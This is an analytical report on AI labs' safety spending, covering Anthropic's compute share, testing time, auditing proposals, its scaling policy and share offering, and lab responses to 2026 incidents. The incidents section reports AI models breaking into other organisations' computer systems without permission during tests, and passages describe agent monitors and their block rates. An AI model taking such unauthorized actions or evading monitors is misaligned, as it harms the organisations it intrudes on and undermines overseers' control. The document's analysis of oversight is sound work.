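Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the same thing from what the companies publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts only in 2023. He had Gemini, an AI model, use each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke used these results to estimate how the share of safety research at each company had changed over time.

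The safety share of OpenAI's posts was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's had fallen steadily. Finke called the fall the biggest surprise, since Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. He suggested that this reputation mostly dated from 2023. Alternatively, he said, the share of safety research inside the company might not have changed, and the people who build products such as its coding assistant might have started to write more posts.

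*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also appears to omit much of Anthropic's safety work. After Finke posted the analysis to a discussion forum, a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of this work on a separate alignment blog, and Finke agreed that a new version should include it. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over the years, that alone could produce a downward trend. The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, and with so few, a company that devoted half its posts to safety could easily appear to devote anywhere from 30% to 70% in a given year. Finke smoothed the results across years, but his margins of error for the three companies still overlapped or nearly did.

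Another reader raised the more serious objection that companies publish little of the research that makes their main models more capable. They keep that research from competitors but have less reason to hide safety work. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety then makes up 10% of its research but 40% of its publications. The next year it does the same research but adds 20 posts about products, and safety's share of its publications falls to 20%.

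Finke asked whether successful results might appear after about six months, and the reader said they rarely do. DeepMind presents a different problem, because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its general-purpose models, which lowers its safety share. Finke described the analysis as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. That seems right, since the analysis is decent evidence of what the companies choose to talk about but almost no evidence of their budgets.

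### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development went to safety during the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. This is the first figure from a frontier developer that describes how it actually divided its compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety here includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

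Anthropic gave a second figure of 12%, which news reports interpret differently. Soni, reporting for Reuters, wrote that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. Infobae, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, give the same interpretation. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work at all. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote more loosely that 6–12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring".

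The reading in Reuters is almost certainly right. Four accounts written separately agree on it, and Park's includes a table that puts safety's share at 6% of all AI research and 12% of the part that AI led. Because the second figure covers only a subset of the research, the two can't be added together or treated as a range for the whole company. They also imply that safety research was more automated than the rest. For example, if AI-led work used 20% of all research compute, it must have used 40% of safety compute.

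Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The effect of this choice depends on how much research serves both. In a hypothetical case with 100 units of research compute, three go purely to safety, three mainly to safety with some benefit to capability, ten equally to both and 84 mainly to capability. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6%, assuming that it counts the mainly-safety work as safety. Adding the work that served both equally would give 16%. A stricter rule that excluded anything useful for capability would give 3%.

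The choice of denominator matters almost as much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for companies to report their compute and gives an invented example of what a developer might disclose. The imaginary company uses 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on research with little benefit to capability, which would include most pure safety research, and 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse by customers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. That company could truthfully report any of the figures below.

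| What counts as safety | Share of what | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11.1% |

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it would be a smaller share of the company's total compute. It is therefore not comparable with the 1–2% of total compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received. The OpenAI figure also covers only one team.

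A single week is a small sample. If Anthropic had been finishing a large training run that week, the safety share would have been lower than in a quiet week, even if safety researchers had received the same compute. Soni reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, which should show how much the share varies. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

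With those cautions, 6% is less than a fifth of the one-third benchmark and close to the 5% that Gan assumed in his model of three racing labs. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers whole research budgets and includes "ethical use". Still, the classification rule could explain the gap only if a great deal of Anthropic's research serves safety and capability equally.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number. It could have made itself look better by counting mixed work as safety or quoting only the 12%. But it chose the categories and did the sorting itself, which is a weakness. According to Park, outsiders could check the result if Anthropic published its definitions and let someone rerun its classifier, the software that sorts the computing jobs, on a random sample.

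### Days of testing

Before a company releases a model, its staff and outside specialists test for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing time is one of the few parts of a safety budget that outsiders see firsthand, because some of them do the testing.

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle's Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the later model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing.

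OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, since a company that runs 10,000 automated tests overnight may learn more than one that pays a few specialists to type questions for a month. But automated tests mostly look for problems that people have already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that specialists find others only after working with a model for a long time. The newspaper's sources described a change at one company, so their account does not show how long its competitors spent on testing.

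Since then, the better-documented change has been in how much some outsiders are allowed to see. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. It also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and interviews with researchers for a months-long study. That study measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was not a pre-release test, so it doesn't show that release testing has become longer. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. Such reports could give a better idea of what testing misses than the number of days spent testing.

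### Is spending a fair measure of safety?

All these estimates measure effort, and the same effort can produce very different amounts of safety. Much research also serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions makes it safer in some respects and easier to sell. Such work may be some of the most useful safety research, but the company would probably have done it anyway, so it is weak evidence against underfunding. Anthropic's 6% is a better guide here than a count of safety staff because it leaves out work that mixes the two purposes evenly, though some of the work it includes may still be profitable.

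Some spending also rises because a company has created more danger. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents, it would have to roughly double the screening. If it counted screening as safety spending, its safety budget would grow without making the company safer, much as maintenance spending at Texas City rose because equipment kept breaking down.

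Relabelling is harder to see in AI research than in a nursing home's accounts. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about companies misclassifying capability research as safety research, which they point out can happen without anyone lying. Once managers know a figure will be published, a researcher whose project mixes safety and capability work has a reason to describe it as safety work, and a manager has little reason to object. This is less of a problem when a company first publishes a figure than when it later has to keep that figure above a promised level.

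#### When AI does the research

Automation makes staff numbers a worse guide to how much work gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. She reasoned that methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress if compute growth does not speed up.

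Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If compute for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra put the present speed-up at perhaps ten times. She stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12.

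On that estimate, 119 safety staff might do as much as 1,190 did before. Safety's share of the work would not rise, since AI speeds up the other researchers too. But a low headcount would be weaker evidence of low effort than it was in 2023, and compute would matter more. Under the same assumptions, safety researchers who work ten times as fast but get no extra compute make progress only about 3.2 times as fast. To double that rate, the company would have to give them four times the compute.

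Compute can also cost far more than staff. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research compute, uses 6% of it for safety, and pays each of its 119 safety employees $1 million a year. Its safety budget would be $600 million for compute and $119 million for staff, so an estimate based on staff alone would miss more than four-fifths of the total.

#### Money, people or ideas

A larger budget helps only if safety research is short of money. According to Business Today, Anthropic says that some of this research depends more on human expertise than on compute. For example, five people studying how a model might deceive its testers could use almost no compute and still produce more valuable work than a large experiment.

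The columnist who commissioned the staff count complained that one person was the main author of Anthropic's long document on its model's values, and that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. The columnist meant these as examples of how little the companies put into work that earns them praise. They could equally be evidence that headcount is a poor measure, since the protein team achieved a great deal with 0.3% of DeepMind's workforce.

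There is some direct evidence that staff time is scarce. According to its public list of changes to its safety goals, in May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted the resources for another safety goal that it thought would do more good, and it had come to doubt that one of the ideas, isolated computer networks, would be feasible within a year or two. Both explanations are reasonable, but a company chooses how many people it hires, so a shortage of staff for two worthwhile safety projects may itself result from the budget.

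A few critics think that estimating safety spending is pointless. One reader of Finke's analysis argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because governments would find it easier to shut the companies down. If that were true, a 30% safety share would be no better than 6%. Few people who work on the problem would go that far, and the argument leaves out the smaller harms that testing and monitoring can prevent. But every spending benchmark does assume that the next dollar buys some safety, and Jones, too, had to guess how much.

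At OpenAI, the evidence points more clearly to compute as the constraint, since the Superalignment team reportedly could not get enough for its more ambitious ideas. A low safety share is therefore most worrying where researchers have work ready to run and managers refuse it. Without information about refused work, a 6% share could reflect a company's reluctance to spend on safety, a shortage of good projects or a kind of research that needs little compute.

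Measuring results would avoid some of these problems but create others. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August, and about 50 serious cases a week went to human reviewers. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of what they do. BP had the same difficulty with its low injury rate. Park suggests that developers publish how often their monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour and let outsiders try to get past them. A developer could, for example, plant 1,000 forbidden actions and report how many its monitor stopped. This would measure protection against dangers the developer already understands, which is only part of what safety research is for.

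### What an auditable figure would need

Anthropic measures compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Processors are expensive and companies have to keep track of them, but verifying what the processors were doing is much harder.

In the procedure Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log every job on its processors, recording the hours it took, the type of chip, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip can be worth several on an old one. This step would have mattered at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team reportedly had mostly the oldest chips. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, counting anything that helped capability at all as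 capability work.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates and an estimate of its errors. An outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen also want the company to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability category, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 would miss all of it about 4% of the time. If a twentieth did, the figure would be about 21%. These odds assume that the descriptions are honest, so an auditor would also need to see the code.

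Misreporting should also have consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under California law, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully before signing. This would not stop a company from running capability research on processors left out of the log, another of their main worries.

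Their system may be too coarse to measure a safety budget, because they designed it to verify a slowdown. In their example, slowing down cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, and an auditor could confirm such a large change despite some mistakes. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that the imaginary company uses for non-capability research. An auditor of safety spending would therefore have to examine the small safety category much more closely than the rest.

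Experience so far suggests that access to evidence is easier to arrange than permission to publish it. METR published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the decision was right. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

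Anthropic's reason is a good one for hiding research methods, but a much weaker one for hiding total safety spending, because competitors would learn very little from it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies share some sensitive statistics only with governments or auditors. It also recommends using several measures, because each has different weaknesses. An auditor with access to payroll, time records and compute logs could catch a company that raised its safety share in one of them by reclassifying work.

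Even a perfect compute log would not show how much compute the safety researchers had requested, and records of requests proved the most useful kind at PG&E. If the researchers requested 10% of research compute and received 6%, an auditor could ask who refused the rest and why. If they requested 6% and received all of it, more compute would probably achieve little until the company hired more people or found better projects for them.

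## Anthropic's account of its own incentives, from its safety policy to its share offering

Anthropic has described in its own documents why a developer may find safety work hard to fund. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that its seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. They also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, so Anthropic has had to compete with the companies it hoped to influence. The most revealing of its documents are the February 2026 version of its safety framework and the prospectus for its share offering that autumn.

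### What the 2023 pledge required

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic says it pledged in September 2023 not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it had to pause development and release, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

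The pledge gave executives a commercial reason to fund safety. Suppose a new model will bring in $500 million a month, and its safeguards will be two months late unless the safety team gets another $100 million. Under the pledge, refusing the money delays the model and costs the company $1 billion in sales, so executives approve the funding. Without the pledge, they can refuse and still release the model on time.

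In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the pledge had worked in roughly this way, pushing the company to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025 at what it called a reasonable cost. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the pledge worked while it was fairly cheap to keep. Anthropic had left the safeguards for more dangerous models largely undefined.

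### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take but says it cannot commit to taking alone. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, the industry list calls for security that even the most capable governments would struggle to break. In its own list, Anthropic promises research projects into ways to achieve such security.

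Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one company stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its post: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the American government had moved slowly on safety, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining those safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. OpenAI's executives were less candid about the company's 20% promise, reinterpreting it while saying they were keeping it.

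Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader cuts its precautions because a rival is close.

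The argument against pausing alone is persuasive, but it is a poor reason for a small safety budget. Anthropic reported using roughly 6% of its research compute for safety. Doubling that share would leave about 6% less compute for its other research, which would slow the company slightly, and far less than a pause would.

### Public goals instead of a deadline

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work. It explained that such work would otherwise be "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". Anthropic wrote that the work can require sacrifices from other parts of the company and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial ...". This is an unusually plain admission that safety can lose out to other priorities when the company allocates money and staff.

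The roadmap is meant to make losing that contest embarrassing. All full-time employees and the board can see the goals, and the public can see a redacted version. Anthropic grades its own progress and must discuss missed goals in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. A manager who moves engineers off a safety project therefore risks missing a goal in a way that colleagues and outsiders will notice.

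But Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". In the example above, executives who refuse the $100 million would miss a published date and still release the model. Anthropic postponed its "moonshot" security projects in May 2026 despite having published the roadmap. The company also chooses the goals, so it could set modest ones and meet them with a small budget.

The policy also gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but it does not define "sufficient". The officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, which is more power than many safety managers have. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. A roughly annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so a reviewer could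 approve the process without asking whether the budget was too small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, with the same main sections.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). At that price, the 956 million shares the company itself sold were worth about $79 billion before fees.

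Anthropic wrote most frankly about safety costs in a September draft of its IPO filing, which Reuters reviewed. It described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and the returns on them as unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, but did not disclose how much it spent on safety.

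Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because they can be liable for what they leave out. Anthropic's draft alone is therefore weak evidence that executives resent paying for safety. It is more convincing because the company had described the same conflict in its safety policy seven months earlier, for a different audience.

The phrase "limited funds" needs some qualification. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures that the blogger thezvi quotes from the October filing. Hiring 100 more safety researchers at $1 million a year each would cost less than 0.1% of that.

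Compute is a tighter constraint because Anthropic has already promised to buy so much of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments at roughly $500 billion, some lasting ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $4 billion a month, which the company would owe even if it paused. Its income depends mostly on how much customers use its models. Slower growth could therefore make these bills hard to pay, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

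Anthropic would also lose customers if it fell behind. In the September draft, it said that new models drive usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Many customers can leave at any time, and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. thezvi interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, and that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

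Anthropic's conduct that autumn fits this reading. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new model, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that a developer will ask for a common rule while racing without one, and the request may be sincere.

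Anthropic also gave investors reasons to doubt that a larger safety budget would be enough. New models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that the company's models increasingly do its safety research and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. If that happened, Anthropic might double the compute for safety research and still get less reliable results.

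It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies even to Anthropic, whose outstanding shares were worth as much as $1.5 trillion on their first day of trading, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

### Who could protect a safety budget

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who spend money on safety at the expense of profit can cite this duty in their defence. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon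 opportunities for this reason. But a duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight each should get, so directors could also use it to defend a small safety budget.

The table shows who holds power over the company, based on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and thezvi's reading of the filing.

| Who | Main power | What they could do about safety spending |
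|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through a single special share | 50.1% of votes on most matters | Resist investors who want cuts, or support cuts themselves |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Replace directors who neglect safety |
| Other employees | Votes on a few special matters | Join the founders in overruling the trust |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of votes on most matters | Sell their shares |

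This arrangement strongly protects a safety budget from shareholders' votes. A hedge fund could not outvote the founders even if it bought every share on the market. But shareholders who wanted Anthropic to spend more on safety would be equally powerless.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. This rule leaves a gap in the protection, because investors could gain influence just when the founders are divided over whether to put safety or revenue first.

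The trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can change the board but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Under the safety policy, the trust and the board must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. This makes it harder for executives to decide on their own that competition justifies going ahead.

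The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer committed to safety. Before the prospectus became public, itbb argued in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the trust was the only remaining body that might hold back a training run, because the company's policy, customers, suppliers and shareholders could not.

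The board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Its members could do as PG&E's auditors did and ask what the safety teams requested and what managers refused.

Investors can also exert pressure without voting. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in two days, according to the Hindustan Times. Shares recovered, partly because he and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, but a similar fall now would reduce its employees' wealth and make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. The founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave them about $4 billion each on average.

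Anthropic's structure can therefore stop shareholders from ordering cuts to safety research, but it does not remove the founders' own interest in the share price. It also does not guarantee safety research a minimum amount of money or compute.

### A race to the top

Anthropic justifies competing at the frontier by arguing that a careful company can raise everyone's standards, which it calls a "race to the top". It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic did influence others, but publishing a framework costs little, so these changes do not show that rivals spent more on safety. Rivals that copied Anthropic's pledge could also drop it, as Anthropic did.

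Anthropic also argues that safety attracts customers. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In the draft prospectus, the company said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. It also described capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

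Although they seem inconsistent, these claims and Anthropic's admission that safety work can conflict with commercial priorities probably refer to different kinds of safety work. Customers pay for reliability they can see, so research on dangers hidden from them is the most likely to lose compute to other projects within the company.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His account alone would be weak evidence after such a short time there, but it closely matches what Anthropic wrote in its own policy.

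Other critics doubt the company's motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that AI companies' calls for caution seem designed to win over investors and could help them shut out smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's AI testing centre, objected that the companies are writing their own auditing standards. Stosz's criticism is stronger, because warning of human extinction is an odd way to attract investors, though thezvi thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

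The deeper disagreement is about whether Anthropic's good influence outweighs the pressure it adds as another fast competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster about as much as halving the enmity between them lowers it. By that rough guide, a careful newcomer has to change its rivals' behaviour a good deal to offset the risk it adds by joining the race.

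## Safety resources after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without permission during a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had done the same to three organisations. Meta disclosed a case in August and Google disclosed three in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's cases dated from May, but it reported them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

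Before July, safety teams had to rely mostly on forecasts to argue for more compute. Afterwards they could cite break-ins that had disrupted the developers' research and exposed the companies to legal claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, expanded their monitoring and moved resources to safety.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but did not give a figure.

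On 7 August, early tests suggested that an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then required Astra to run in its most secure research systems. Many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them there, but safety and alignment jobs got priority. Because OpenAI was short of secure computing space, this priority was also a safety resource.

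Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. Altman, quoted by thezvi, said the shift included "a lot of compute" for both alignment research and new monitoring systems.

### What monitoring costs

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models could use software tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models, and every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more compute. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

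OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. The figure happens to match the company's 2023 promise, and a pseudonymous commentator whom thezvi identifies as an OpenAI employee joked "superalignment achieved".

The two 20% figures match by coincidence. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring would use the equivalent of 2% of the company's total compute if monitored inference made up 10% of that total, and 6% if it made up 30%. The Superalignment team was also trying to learn how to control future models, whereas monitoring catches bad behaviour by present ones.

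A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. The company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors will bear the cost for now, and executives looking for savings will have a reason to reduce it.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that 5–10% of compute had moved to safety. Chen is in a position to know. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he leaves decisions about research compute to Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If Chen meant research compute, the transfer alone was about as large as everything Anthropic counted as safety research in July.

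The amount of compute a company moves to safety does not show how much it devotes to safety in total. A company that moved 5% of its compute might have gone from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 15%. If Chen's figure includes monitoring, part of that compute is needed to operate more dangerous models and does not add to alignment research.

### Where the restricted compute went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company restricted Astra, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

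The other figures can be calculated from these three percentages. The 17.2% rise in the other models' allocation equals 85% of what Astra lost, so the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many processors as Astra. The table shows the results for an assumed total of 100 units before the restriction.

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
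| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Total processor use fell by only about 2%. Processors cost nearly as much idle as busy, so researchers who could not use them for Astra ran other experiments. OpenAI also concluded that compute under new controls will shift to other uses.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the data as evidence that OpenAI had not slowed down. That is a fair comment on the company's overall pace, but it is harsh on the restriction, because OpenAI's aim was to keep one dangerous model in secure systems, not to leave processors idle.

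The data cover only reinforcement learning and do not separate safety research from other research. Most of the Astra-class work between 20 July and 6 August was testing new safeguards, so some of the compute that Astra lost may have been for safety work.

Restricting a model therefore does not by itself increase the safety budget. Someone has to assign the freed processors to safety researchers before other teams take them. In the example above, giving safety researchers half of what Astra lost would have raised their share of this compute by about 7.5 percentage points.

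OpenAI ran more experiments despite the restrictions. The number per active researcher reached its highest level in August, partly because the company had more compute than in 2025. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September and that within days Pachocki was calling for voluntary slowdowns across the industry.

### Anthropic moves its staff

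In August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web. But on 1 September it disclosed that it had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure.

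Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before its incidents became public. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to product work.

Anthropic made a larger change on 30 November, when it postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. It had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI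 model*.

Early in the year Glass.ai counted 119 people working full time on safety at Anthropic, a figure Anthropic considered far too low. Adding 100 people and, say, three dozen more would slightly more than double that count. Safety research will not speed up in proportion unless compute is moved to it along with the people.

In April Anthropic gave up new product features to strengthen security. The autumn transfers took people mainly from the teams that train and run models, so they should also slow the work that makes models more capable. They therefore weaken Anthropic's competitive position more than the April decision did, and are better evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices.

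According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models, so the delay is much less drastic than stopping all development.

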